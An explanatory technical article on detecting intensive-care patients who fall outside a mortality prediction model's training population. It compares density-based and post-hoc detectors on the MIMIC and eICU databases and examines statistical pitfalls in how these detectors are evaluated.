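# Detecting intensive-care patients who fall just outside a prediction model's training population

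## Intensive-care prediction and patients outside the training population

Clinical prediction models estimate how likely an outcome is from the measurements in a patient's record. In intensive care, the outcome is often death in hospital. Developers train a model on past patients and test its accuracy on similar patients. These tests don't show how accurate the model will be for a kind of patient missing from both the training and test data. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag such patients individually, before anyone acts on the prediction.

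Suppose a hospital has trained a mortality model only on women, and then receives a man's record. The model will still produce a probability of death, because his heart rate, blood pressure and blood glucose fill the same columns as a woman's, with values in much the same ranges. A separate program, the detector, compares his record with the training data to determine whether to attach a warning to the prediction. Researchers call the women in-distribution (ID), because they come from the same population as the training data, and the man out-of-distribution (OOD).

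To test a detector, researchers can remove a group of patients, such as men, from the training data and bring them back at test time. No sensible hospital would leave men out of a mortality model, but doing so on purpose lets researchers know whether each test patient belongs to the withheld group. If the record included sex, one line of code would identify the men. The detector is meant to catch differences that nobody wrote a rule for, so the interesting test is whether it can identify a man from his physiology.

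### From two days of monitoring to a row of numbers

The usual task is to predict, from the first 48 hours in intensive care, whether the patient will die before leaving hospital. *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) made it one of four public benchmark tasks. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) used it in one of the first comparisons of OOD detectors on hospital records. Ulmer and colleagues included only adults who stayed at least 48 hours. That rule excludes many patients, since the median intensive-care stay is 2.1 days in one of their two databases and 1.57 days in the other.

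Two days of intensive care produce irregular time series, because heart rate may be recorded every hour but blood pH only when someone draws blood. Most detectors need a fixed number of columns, so researchers summarise each variable over seven windows: the whole series and its first and last 10%, 25% and 50%. For each window they calculate the mean, minimum, maximum, standard deviation, skewness (how lopsided the values are around their mean) and number of measurements, which gives 42 columns per variable. Ulmer and colleagues used 14 variables, including blood pressure, temperature, oxygen saturation and the Glasgow coma scale (a bedside rating of consciousness) but not sex, and so had 588 columns. They took this method from the logistic regression model in the earlier benchmark, where 17 variables give 714 columns, according to *HydaLearn* (2020).

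If a patient's heart rate climbs from 80 to 120 over the two days, the features still show the rise as a difference between the means of the first and last windows. A brief collapse in blood pressure shows up as a low minimum, but its timing is recorded only roughly. Unlike the other features, the counts depend on the staff as well as on the patient's body, so two groups with identical physiology will look different in the table if one ward takes blood more often. Missing values have the opposite effect, because Ulmer and colleagues replaced them with the column's average, which makes a sparsely measured patient look more ordinary in those columns than he may be.

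### Three databases

Much of the evidence on detection comes from three public American databases. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV are successive collections from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*; Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). The third, eICU, pools records from hospitals across the United States that use a remote monitoring service from Philips (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018, *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*).

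| Database | Hospitals | Period | Intensive-care stays | Patients | Men | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (adults) | 1 | 2001–2012 | 53,423 | 38,597 | 55.9% | 11.5% |
| MIMIC-IV (version 2.2) | 1 | 2008–2019 | 73,181 | 50,920 | 55.8% | 11.6% |
| eICU | 208 | 2014–2015 | 200,859 | 139,367 | 54.0% | 9.0% |

MIMIC-IV has grown since then. Version 3.1 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*) runs to 2022 and holds 94,458 stays by 65,366 people. The two MIMIC databases come from the same Boston hospital and overlap from 2008 to 2012, so a finding that holds in both is weaker evidence than one confirmed in two independent databases. That hospital does not take part in the eICU programme, so eICU provides a separate check. The eICU hospitals differ in how they keep records, and only 152 of the 208 have any data in the drug infusion table.

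Data preparation also changes the population. Ulmer and colleagues filtered eICU to 38,072 stays, 12.53% of which ended in death. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) used the same published preprocessing pipeline and nearly the same age and length-of-stay rules, but its cohort had 54,826 patients and a death rate of 6.77%. The larger cohort has about a thousand fewer deaths than the smaller one (roughly 3,700 against 4,800), so the smaller cannot be a subset of it. Two papers that train on eICU may therefore mean different things by "in-distribution".

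### What counts as outside

Here x is a patient's row of features and y is the outcome. Training patients come from a distribution p, and the patients the hospital later uses the model on come from a distribution q. Ulmer and colleagues call a patient out-of-distribution (OOD) when there is a covariate shift between the two, which they define as a difference in the distribution of the features, p(x) ≠ q(x). In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) list changes in demographics, treatment protocols and how staff collect the data as the ordinary causes.

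Stricter definitions of covariate shift also require p(y|x) = q(y|x), meaning that two patients with identical records have the same risk of death whichever population they belong to. Ulmer and colleagues drop this condition. If a man and a woman with the same 588 numbers have different risks, the model can be wrong about the man even when his record looks entirely typical of a woman's, and no score calculated from x alone can reveal the error. The definition also concerns populations, while a detector works on single patients. Men as a group may differ from women as a group even though an individual man has a record that many women could have had.

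Near-OOD patients come from the same data source as the training patients and resemble them, like the men in the example. Far-OOD patients have records that differ plainly from the training data, and researchers usually use patients from a second database to represent them. Azizmalayeri and colleagues label each split near-OOD or far-OOD by how they built it, which they describe as a convention from computer vision. Zadorozhny and colleagues focus on near-OOD patients because they consider these patients more relevant in practice and harder to detect.

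Researchers apply the label "near" without first measuring a distance, so it covers very unequal cases. In one near-OOD split of MIMIC-IV, the model is trained on patients whose first unit was the cardiovascular unit, and all other patients are treated as OOD. In MIMIC-III, which comes from the same hospital, circulatory disease was the main diagnosis for 78.6% of stays in the cardiac surgery unit and 13.6% in the medical unit. Hospital mortality was 4.6% in the cardiac surgery unit and 14.5% in the medical unit. Men and women probably differ much less.

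Other fields define near-OOD differently. *Using Variational Autoencoders for Out of Distribution Detection*, a study of tissue slides, uses the term for slides with the same main tissue type but a different diagnosis, and two detectors separate the slides almost perfectly. *Few-shot out-of-distribution detection for automated screening in retinal OCT images* uses it for scans showing other eye diseases. The best detector reaches an AUROC (explained below) of 93.5%, though its training included four examples of each disease it later had to detect. Good near-OOD results in either setting are little evidence that a detector would flag male patients when the prediction model was trained on women.

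### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each patient a novelty score, f(x), which is higher for patients less like those in the training data. Density-based detectors learn what training records look like without using the mortality model, while post-hoc detectors calculate the score from the trained model's outputs or internal features. The hospital picks a threshold λ, and the software flags every patient with f(x) ≥ λ.

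Take five women and five men, with scores as follows:

| Patients | Novelty scores |
|---|---|
| Women (ID) | 10, 14, 21, 26, 38 |
| Men (OOD) | 12, 19, 24, 31, 45 |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD patient gets a higher score than a random ID patient. Calculating it doesn't require a threshold. There are 25 pairs of one man and one woman. The man scoring 12 beats one woman, the man scoring 19 beats two, and the others beat three, four and five. That makes 15 wins out of 25, an AUROC of 60%, where random scoring would give about 50%. Ties would count as half a win.

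The other common measure, FPR95, is the share of ID patients the detector flags by mistake when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD patients. Lower values are better. With five men, catching 95% means catching all five, so the threshold must drop to 12. Four of the five women score above that, so FPR95 is 80%. A detector that assigns scores at random has an FPR95 of about 95%, because it flags ID and OOD patients at the same rate.

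AUROC also measures how well the mortality model itself separates patients who died from survivors. Most of the mortality models that Ulmer and colleagues trained scored between 82% and 85%. A model can score that well while its detector scores 50%, because predicting death and detecting patients outside the training population are separate tasks.

### Three meanings of beating chance

When a paper reports that a detector scored 53%, "better than chance" can mean that the difference from chance is too large to be luck in the sampling of patients, that it recurs when researchers repeat the experiment, or that it would be useful at the bedside.

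For sampling luck there is an exact formula. The number of wins in the pair-counting exercise is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, a standard tool for comparing two groups by rank. If the scores carry no information and there are no ties, U has variance n₁n₂(n₁ + n₂ + 1)/12, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of ID and OOD patients. The AUROC is U divided by n₁n₂, so its standard error under pure chance is

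√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₂)).

The standard error is 0.19 for five women and five men, so the 60% in the example is only about half a standard error above chance and can't be distinguished from it. The standard error falls to 0.029 for 200 patients per group and about 0.006 for 5,000. With 5,000 per group, 53% is more than five standard errors above 50%, so the difference is statistically significant. The formula assumes that patients are independent, which is doubtful when many of them share a hospital and its practices, so the true uncertainty in eICU is probably somewhat larger. By contrast, Harutyunyan and colleagues found that most differences between their mortality prediction models were not significant. They computed confidence intervals by resampling their test set 10,000 times, and attributed the lack of significance to the test set's small size.

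The same method also gives a slightly different AUROC each time it is run, because neural networks start training from random weights and researchers usually divide patients into training and test sets at random. Azizmalayeri and colleagues therefore average over several runs and report the spread. But a small spread in one database doesn't guarantee a similar result in another. One of their scores rates a patient as novel when the mortality model's prediction is uncertain. With women as ID and the same type of network, it averaged 55.1% in eICU and 46.4% in MIMIC-IV, on opposite sides of chance (50%), with a spread of about half a point in each. Reversing the score in MIMIC-IV would give 53.6%, but a hospital would need men's records to know to do that, and it could use those records to train the model instead.

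If men's and women's scores both follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 53% means that the two curves lie about a tenth of a standard deviation apart. A detector set to catch 95% of the men would then also flag about 94% of the women, and doctors would lose the model's advice for nearly all the patients it was built for. A stricter threshold that flags only 5% of the women would catch about 6% of the men. If one admission in twenty is a man, roughly 6% of the warnings at that threshold would concern men, compared with 5% if warnings were assigned at random. Including more patients in the study would shrink the standard error but not change these figures.

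Even with a much higher AUROC, a detector might not flag the patients whose predictions are bad. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* (2026) points out that detectors using only patient features cannot tell whether a patient differs from the training population in a variable that matters for the prediction or in one that does not. For example, a patient might be flagged because of a measurement that the mortality model barely uses.

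### Picking the winner afterwards

Detection studies usually test several detectors. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested 24, including 17 that run on top of a mortality model. They tried those 17 on three types of network, which gave 58 results for every split. If every detector were no better than chance and the 58 results were independent, the probability that at least one would pass a one-sided test at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁸, or about 95%. The best result would be on average 2.3 standard errors above chance, which is an AUROC of 51.3% with 5,000 patients per group and nearly 57% with 200. Many of the real detectors are closely related and read the same network output, so their results are not independent and the true inflation is smaller.

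Large samples mostly remove that kind of luck, but not a second kind that is probably more serious here. A detector can perform consistently better than others on one split because of some quirk of that database, and consistently worse on another. Anyone who picks the highest of 58 results knows which group was withheld, but a hospital doesn't know in advance what kind of unfamiliar patient will arrive. The fair procedure is to choose the detector using some withheld groups and report its score on different ones.

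## Detectors that learn what patient records look like

ICU studies have tested seven density-based detectors. None of them uses the mortality model, so a developer can replace that model without refitting the detector. Each detector defines "ordinary" records differently, so they miss different patients.

### Two blood pressures

Suppose systolic pressure averages 120 mmHg among the training patients, with a standard deviation of 20, and diastolic pressure averages 60, with a standard deviation of 10. The two have a correlation of 0.8 and follow a joint bell curve. One new patient has a pressure of 150/75 and another has 150/45. All four readings lie 1.5 standard deviations from their averages, so a rule that checks each reading separately passes both patients. But a systolic pressure of 150 usually comes with a diastolic pressure of about 72, so the patient at 150/45 is unusual and might,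 for instance, have a leaking aortic valve.

The two patients are at (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), measured in standard deviations from the mean, so they are equally far from it. Training patients vary a lot in the direction where both pressures rise together (variance 1 + 0.8 = 1.8) and little in the direction where one rises as the other falls (1 − 0.8 = 0.2). The first patient differs from the mean only in the high-variance direction, and the second only in the low-variance direction.

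Probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA), a method from 1999, fits this kind of bell curve to many columns at once. It assumes that a record arises as x = Wz + μ + ε, where z is a short list of hidden normal variables, W spreads them over the columns, μ is the average record and ε is noise with the same variance σ² in every column. Records then have covariance C = WWᵀ + σ²I, and the score is the negative log-likelihood, with d the number of columns:

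f(x) = ½[(x − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(x − μ) + log|C| + d·log 2π].

The first term in the brackets is a squared distance from the average patient that gives more weight to deviations in directions where training patients vary little. It is 4.5/1.8 = 2.5 for the patient at 150/75 and 4.5/0.2 = 22.5 for the patient at 150/45. About 29% of training patients would have a higher value than the first patient, and about one in 77,000 would have a higher value than the second.

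PPCA therefore detects broken correlations as well as extreme values, provided the relationships between variables are roughly linear. It misses patients who fall in gaps in the training data. For example, if the training patients form two separate clusters, PPCA scores patients in the empty space between them as the most typical.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder (AE) is a pair of neural networks. The encoder g compresses a record into a short code, and the decoder h rebuilds the record from it. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt record, and the score is the same quantity for a new patient:

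f(x) = ‖x − h(g(x))‖².

In their study of intensive-care patients in Amsterdam, Zadorozhny and colleagues used a code of 20 numbers for 56 columns. A code that short can't store each column separately, so the networks have to exploit regularities in the training records. For the two blood pressures, let the code be a single number and both networks linear. The decoder can then produce only pairs of pressures that rise and fall together. It rebuilds 150/75 perfectly but turns 150/45 into 120/60. A third patient, at 200/100, shows the weakness of this score:

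| Blood pressure | Reconstruction error | Squared distance in PPCA | PPCA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150/75 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 150/45 | 4.5 | 22.5 | 12.6 |
| 200/100 | 0 | 17.8 | 10.2 |

Both of the third patient's readings are four standard deviations above average, yet his reconstruction error is zero because the two readings are high together. Real autoencoders are not linear and usually rebuild extreme values less accurately, but an extreme record can still be easy to rebuild. On the other hand, the error is a sum over columns, so the software can show a doctor which measurements it failed to rebuild.

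In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, q(z|x), instead of a single code. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises codes whose distribution is far from a standard bell curve. The patient at 200/100 needs a code far from zero, so the second term would be large for him. However, Zadorozhny and colleagues used only the VAE's reconstruction error as its score, without the second term. In the benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, the AE and the VAE scored within a point of each other on every split.

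Squared error suits continuous columns. HI-VAE, the mixed-type version of the VAE, gives each column a distribution suited to its data type, such as a bell curve for temperature, a Poisson distribution for a count and a list of probabilities for a category. Its score is −Σ log p(xⱼ|z), summed over only the recorded columns, so missing values don't have to be filled in. Its results were erratic, although in theory it is the best fit for hospital data. On the cardiovascular-unit split of MIMIC-IV, its AUROC had a spread of 13.4 points over five runs, against 0.6 for the plain VAE. Its AUROC also stayed close to chance when Azizmalayeri and colleagues multiplied one column by 1,000.

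### Flows, neighbours and Gaussian processes

A normalising flow learns an invertible function T that turns training records into standard normal noise. Its score is

f(x) = −log N(T(x); 0, I) − log|det ∂T/∂x|,

where the last term corrects for how much T stretches or squeezes the space around x. Both ICU studies used a masked autoregressive flow, which takes the columns in order and predicts each from the ones before it. For column i, a network computes an expected value mᵢ and a spread sᵢ from the earlier columns, and the noise value is uᵢ = (xᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ. The score becomes

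f(x) = ½Σuᵢ² + Σ log sᵢ + (d/2)·log 2π.

With systolic pressure first, both patients from the start of the example have u₁ = 1.5. The expected diastolic value is then 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, with a spread of 0.6. The patient at 150/75 gets u₂ = 0.5 and the one at 150/45 gets u₂ = −4.5. The squares of u₁ and u₂ add up to 2.5 for the first patient and 22.5 for the second, as in PPCA. Unlike PPCA, a flow can make mᵢ and sᵢ depend on the earlier columns in any way, and Zadorozhny and colleagues stacked 20 such layers. A flow can therefore follow curves and clusters, but it can also be wrong in more ways where there were few training patients.

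Local outlier factor (LOF) fits no curve at all. It compares how crowded a patient's surroundings are with how crowded the surroundings of the nearest training patients are:

f(x) = (1/k) Σ ρ(o)/ρ(x),

where the sum runs over the k nearest training patients o, and ρ is roughly one divided by the average distance to a record's own neighbours. A score near 1 means that the patient is no more isolated than those neighbours. LOF can catch a patient in the gap between two clusters, where PPCA fails. It relies on plain distance over all columns, though, so a difference confined to a handful of columns can vanish among hundreds of others. It also gets slow with many training patients. Zadorozhny and colleagues needed 68 seconds to calculate how much each column contributed to one patient's LOF score, against less than two for PPCA or the AE.

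DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) is the odd one out, because it also learns from an outcome. A neural network extracts features h(x), under a constraint that keeps it from distorting distances between patients too much. A Gaussian process then makes a prediction from those features, with a standard deviation that grows as the patient gets less like the training data. That standard deviation is the score. In its simplest form it is

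f(x) = √(κ₀ − κᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹κ),

where κ₀ is the new patient's similarity to himself, κ his similarities to a set of reference patients, K their similarities to one another and τ² the noise variance. DUE approximates this with a small number of learned reference points, 50 in the Amsterdam study. Once a patient resembles none of them, the score stops rising, so it can't separate the odd from the very odd. DUE can also miss a difference in a column that doesn't help to predict the outcome.

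### Difficulties of medical tables

These scores are harder to use on a hospital table than to define for two blood pressures. Sex and type of admission have no natural order, and a smooth density fits badly on a column that contains only zeros and ones. For images, researchers handle this by adding a little random noise to the pixel values, but Zadorozhny and colleagues note that this doesn't work for unordered categories. They advise developers to check the share of categorical columns before choosing a detector. In a second version of their table, 84 of the 150 columns were categorical, and they suggest that this could explain why the flow did poorly on patients who died in the unit and had an autopsy. There were only four such patients, so the evidence is very weak.

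Filling a missing value with the column's average can make a patient look more unusual if that column is correlated with others. For example, a patient whose true blood pressure is 150/72 has a squared distance of 2.25. If nobody recorded the diastolic value and the software fills in 60, the distance rises to 6.25, and the share of training patients who lie further out than he does falls from about a third to about 4%. A detector fitted to records with the same kind of filling will partly learn the pattern. Azizmalayeri and colleagues instead removed patients with missing values, and left out some MIMIC-IV variables that most patients lacked. This avoids invented numbers, but it also excludes sparsely measured patients, whom a detector arguably ought to handle.

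A sixth of the columns in these tables record how many measurements were taken. The Amsterdam table also includes flags for whether anyone measured troponin (a sign of heart damage) or cardiac output. A density-based detector treats these columns like any other, so a ward's testing habits alone can trigger a warning.

The number of columns also matters. Some older density estimators get exponentially worse as columns are added, and Zadorozhny and colleagues expect PPCA and the AE to degrade less because they compress the record first. But with many columns, even a perfectly fitted bell curve can miss an unusual combination of values. With 588 columns, the squared distance of a training patient averages 588, with a standard deviation of about 34. The combination 150/45, which was a one-in-77,000 event in a table of two columns, adds only about 20 to that total, less than the ordinary variation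 between patients.

Finally, patients with a rare outcome can look novel even though they belong to the training population. In the Amsterdam data, 4.9% of patients died or returned to intensive care within seven days of discharge. Suppose a detector flags 5% of all ID patients, but flags patients with this outcome at five times the rate of the others. It would then flag about one in five of the patients the prediction model is meant to find. Fitting a separate density to each outcome doesn't solve this, because the right density for a patient depends on an outcome that isn't known yet.

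### When unfamiliar records score as typical

A likelihood model can also fail by rating OOD data as more likely than its own training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored photographs of house numbers. The flow rated the house numbers as more likely, at 2.39 bits per dimension against 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 images (lower means more likely). A VAE and a model that predicts images pixel by pixel also rated the house numbers as more likely. However, a flow trained on house numbers rates CIFAR-10 images as less likely. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, report AUROCs of 6.0% and 5.5% for two flows trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, far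 worse than guessing.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by saying that the house numbers "sit inside" the training data, with about the same mean and a smaller variance. If the two groups have equal means, the expected difference in log-likelihood is approximately

½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p)],

where Σ_p and Σ_q are the covariances of the training and OOD data, and H contains the second derivatives of the log-likelihood at the mean. Near a peak the log-likelihood curves downwards, so a group with less variance gets a higher likelihood. Greying images, which shrinks the variance of their pixels, raised their likelihood as predicted.

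The same thing can happen with blood pressure. Suppose a withheld group has the same average pressures and correlation as the training patients but half the spread, perhaps because a drug infusion keeps their pressures steady. Even if PPCA fits the training population perfectly, its AUROC for this group is 20%. With 20 columns instead of two, it would be below 1%.

Likelihood can also fail to detect a shift in the average. If we replace each patient in the training population whose pressures are jointly below average with a mirror image above average, average systolic pressure rises from 120 to 135. But every mirror image has the same likelihood as the original, so the AUROC is exactly 50%. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, construct similar examples from a two-variable bell curve.

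One proposed remedy flags records whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) starts from the fact that in many dimensions, samples almost never fall near the peak of a distribution. A patient exactly average on all 588 columns would have the highest possible likelihood, but no real patient is average on everything. For a single record, the test becomes f(x) = |−log p(x) − H̄|, where H̄ is the average of −log p over the training records. It would catch the all-average patient but can't catch the mirror-image group, because that group's likelihoods match those of the training patients.

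Zhang and colleagues blame the fitted model, not the idea of using likelihood. No house number belongs in a collection of animals and vehicles, so a perfect model would give it zero density. They also show that a small error can make OOD records look more likely than ID records. Suppose there are a million possible ID records, all equally likely, and 10,000 possible OOD records. If a model wrongly divides 1% of its probability equally among the OOD records, each becomes slightly more probable than any ID record. The average log-probability of ID records falls only from about −13.82 to −13.83, so a developer who checked the model on new ID data would hardly notice.

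This argument works less well for patients. A man's record could often have come from a woman, so a perfect model of women's records should not give it zero density, and this overlap limits any detector. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) disputes the poor-fit account even for images, because in its experiments likelihood also failed to separate OOD images from images the model had generated. Some newer methods don't use the record's likelihood. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), for example, tests whether a flow maps a sample to an unusual region of the noise space.

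Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this failure to what flows learn easily. Their flows learn to predict some of an image's pixels from the others, which is equally easy on both sets because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, whether the picture shows a dog or a house number. When they trained a flow on features from an image-recognition network instead of raw pixels, the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers rose to 73%.

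### Whether tables escape the problem

Zadorozhny and colleagues hypothesised that if neighbouring pixels are the cause, tables should be less affected, since the order of their columns is arbitrary. Kirichenko and colleagues had already tested two tables from particle physics, with 15 and 50 columns, training on one class of event and treating the other as OOD. AUROCs ranged from 71% to 88%, so OOD events usually received lower likelihoods than events from the training class, but the two sets of likelihoods overlapped considerably.

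Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) ran the largest test, in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* They compared a flow with 13 other detectors on 47 tables from ADBench, a public collection. The flow had the highest average AUROC, 85.8%, and they conclude that the paradox is rare in tables. For each method, they used the single setting that gave the best average AUROC over those same tables. A hospital without labelled OOD patients couldn't choose settings this way.

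Their definition of the paradox is also hard to meet. It requires that more than a set share of the other detectors beat the flow, and that every one that beats it does so by more than a threshold. One detector that barely beats the flow therefore rules out the paradox, however badly the flow loses to the rest. On a table called yeast, the flow scored below 50%, but this didn't count as the paradox because only seven of the 13 other detectors beat it, one of them by just 0.0002. Kim and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that the table is hard, since most of the other detectors also scored below 50% on it.

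They say tables are safer because they have fewer dimensions than images and weaker correlations between columns. Neither reason applies well to ICU tables. Most ADBench tables have fewer than 100 columns, whereas Azizmalayeri and colleagues expanded nine monitored variables in MIMIC-IV into 378 columns. Many of these nearly duplicate each other, since the mean heart rate over the first quarter of a stay also contributes to the mean over the first half. A flow can predict such columns from one another much as it predicts pixels from their neighbours, and it may be able to do this for unfamiliar patients too.

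At least one ICU result looks like the paradox. On the cardiovascular-unit split, the flow's AUROC was 31.8%. All 57 other results on that split were higher, the closest by 12 points, so with any modest threshold it would meet even Kim and colleagues' strict definition. PPCA, which also scores by likelihood, reached 75.1%. If the other patients lay inside the training data, PPCA should have failed too, so the flow's fit is the more likely cause. Column count can't fully explain the failure, because the same flow had the best result on one eICU split, where the table was wider.

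More recent detectors are pretrained instead of being fitted to each new dataset. FoMo-0D, a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models), learns outlier detection from simulated tables and then takes a new table's training records as input. *FoMo-X* (Klüttermann, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and adds a four-level severity rating and an estimate of the detector's own uncertainty. The simulated tables have 5 to 100 columns and contain one to five bell-shaped clusters. To make outliers, the simulator widens the clusters in some columns and keeps only points outside the region that holds 90% of the ordinary data. Klüttermann and colleagues tested their additions on simulated data and ADBench, but not on withheld patient groups. Such groups would be a hard test because many of their members lie inside the region that the simulator labels as normal. A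 doctor would also get little explanation for a warning, because the models' training makes it almost impossible to trace a score to particular measurements.

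## Detectors that read the prediction model

A post-hoc detector calculates its novelty score from numbers that the trained mortality model already produces, so the hospital doesn't need a separate model of what records look like. It may also work better on tables with several hundred columns, since training has already picked out the ones that help predict death. But the network can discard everything else. If men's and women's records differ mainly in ways that don't affect the prediction, a post-hoc detector may have little information to tell them apart.

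### Confidence scores

The simplest post-hoc detectors assume that a model is less confident about unfamiliar patients. The last layer of a neural network for mortality typically outputs two numbers, called logits: z₀ for survival and z₁ for death. The softmax function turns them into a predicted risk of death,

p = exp(z₁)/(exp(z₀) + exp(z₁)) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)),

where m = z₁ − z₀ is the log-odds of death. Five common scores use these numbers:

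| Method | Novelty score f(x) |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − max(p, 1 − p) |
| Entropy | −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) |
| Temperature scaling | 1 − max(q, 1 − q), with q = 1/(1 + exp(−m/T)) |
| ODIN | The temperature-scaled score, after a small change to x that raises confidence |
| Energy | −log(exp(z₀) + exp(z₁)) |

Entropy is highest when p is 50% and zero when the model is certain, although Ulmer and colleagues describe it the other way round in their text. A temperature T above 1 pulls all predictions towards 50%. ODIN also shifts every column slightly in the direction that makes the model more confident, assuming that this raises confidence more for familiar inputs. Energy depends on the size of the logits as well as on the difference between them.

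With two outcomes, these scores are nearly the same. Maximum softmax probability and entropy both fall as m moves away from zero in either direction, so they rank patients identically. Dividing m by T doesn't change the order either. Energy can be rewritten as

−(z₀ + z₁)/2 − log(2 cosh(m/2)),

and the second term again depends only on how far m is from zero. The first term could change the ranking, but training does little to develop it. When the model learns from a patient, the usual loss function pushes z₀ and z₁ by equal amounts in opposite directions, which changes their difference much more than their sum.

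The benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues fits this account. Maximum softmax probability, temperature scaling, ODIN and energy all had AUROCs between 65.9% and 66.0% when applied to a plain feed-forward network on the cardiovascular-unit split.

### Uncertainty as predicted risk

The next step is a derivation from the formulas, not an experimental finding. When p is below 50%, the larger of p and 1 − p is 1 − p, so the maximum softmax score is

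f(x) = 1 − (1 − p) = p.

The "uncertainty" of such a patient is simply the predicted risk of death. Here are four patients, with T = 2 for temperature scaling and logits of equal size and opposite sign for energy:

| Patient | Predicted risk | Maximum softmax score | Entropy | Temperature scaling | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.15 | −1.77 |
| B | 10% | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.25 | −1.20 |
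| C | 35% | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.42 | −0.74 |
| D | 80% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.92 |

Every score puts the patients in the order A, B, D, C. Suppose A and B are women, C and D are men, and the hospital trained its model on women. Both men score higher than both women, so the detector's AUROC is 100%. But the scores only reflect that the men are sicker, and a woman with a predicted risk of 35% would get the same score as patient C. If the men had been the healthier pair, the AUROC would have been 0%.

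Few patients are like D, whose score is not their predicted risk. If predicted risks average 13%, close to the death rates in the two cohorts that Ulmer and colleagues used, at most 26% of patients can have a risk of 50% or more, and the real share is probably much smaller. Giving deaths extra weight in training inflates the predicted risks, so more patients will reach 50%. Among the other patients, the AUROC of a confidence score is the probability that a random OOD patient has a higher predicted risk than a random ID patient.

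A modest difference in severity can produce a result that looks like weak detection. Suppose the log-odds of death among ID patients are normally distributed with a mean of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, which gives an average risk of about 14%. If the OOD group's distribution has the same width but a mean 0.3 higher, its typical odds of death are 35% greater. Ignoring the few patients with a risk above 50%, the AUROC is about 56%, even if every OOD record could have come from the training population.

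This could explain part of the 66% on the cardiovascular-unit split, because heart-surgery patients die less often than most other intensive-care patients. It also predicts scores below 50% for patients admitted for planned procedures, who tend to be at lower risk. Ulmer and colleagues found that confidence scores failed much worse than PPCA and the autoencoder on these elective admissions. If men's predicted risk were slightly higher than women's in eICU but slightly lower in MIMIC-IV, that would explain why the same score was above chance in one database and below it in the other.

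Making the model more cautious wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose a model predicts the average risk whenever a patient's record is unlike its training data. If 13% of training patients died, the unfamiliar patient gets a prediction of 13% and a score of 0.13, lower than the scores of patients C and D. Warnings would still go mainly to patients with a substantial predicted risk, and doctors would learn to distrust the model for the patients it was meant to identify.

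### Disagreement between models

A prediction of 30% can mean that about three in ten similar patients died, or that the training data included too few similar patients for a reliable estimate. Researchers call the uncertainty aleatoric if it comes from chance in the outcome, and epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge. Only epistemic uncertainty suggests that a patient is unlike those in the training data, and a single predicted risk doesn't separate the two kinds.

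An ensemble tries to separate them by training K networks from different random starting points. The networks should agree where they had plenty of data and differ where they had little. If network k predicts a risk pₖ and the average is p̄, two common scores are the standard deviation and the mutual information:

√((1/K) Σ(pₖ − p̄)²) and H(p̄) − (1/K) ΣH(pₖ),

where H is the entropy from the table above. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is zero when all the networks agree, however uncertain each of them is.

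| Three predicted risks | Average | Entropy of average | Standard deviation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29%, 30%, 31% | 30% | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 5%, 25%, 60% | 30% | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Entropy is the same for these two patients, while both disagreement scores are higher for the one in the second row. However, the disagreement scores also depend on predicted risk. Suppose the networks' log-odds differ by the same small standard deviation s for every patient. The standard deviation of the predicted risks is then about p̄(1 − p̄)s, and the mutual information is about p̄(1 − p̄)s²/2. Both rise with risk up to 50%, so a patient at 35% gets almost eight times the score of a patient at 3%. Measuring disagreement in log-odds would avoid this.

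Other methods produce several predictions with less computation. Monte Carlo dropout uses one network and randomly switches off some of its units for each prediction. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, and draws a new set of weights for each prediction. Ulmer and colleagues tested both, along with ensembles whose members were trained on different samples of patients and "anchored" ensembles, in which a penalty keeps each member's weights close to a different random set.

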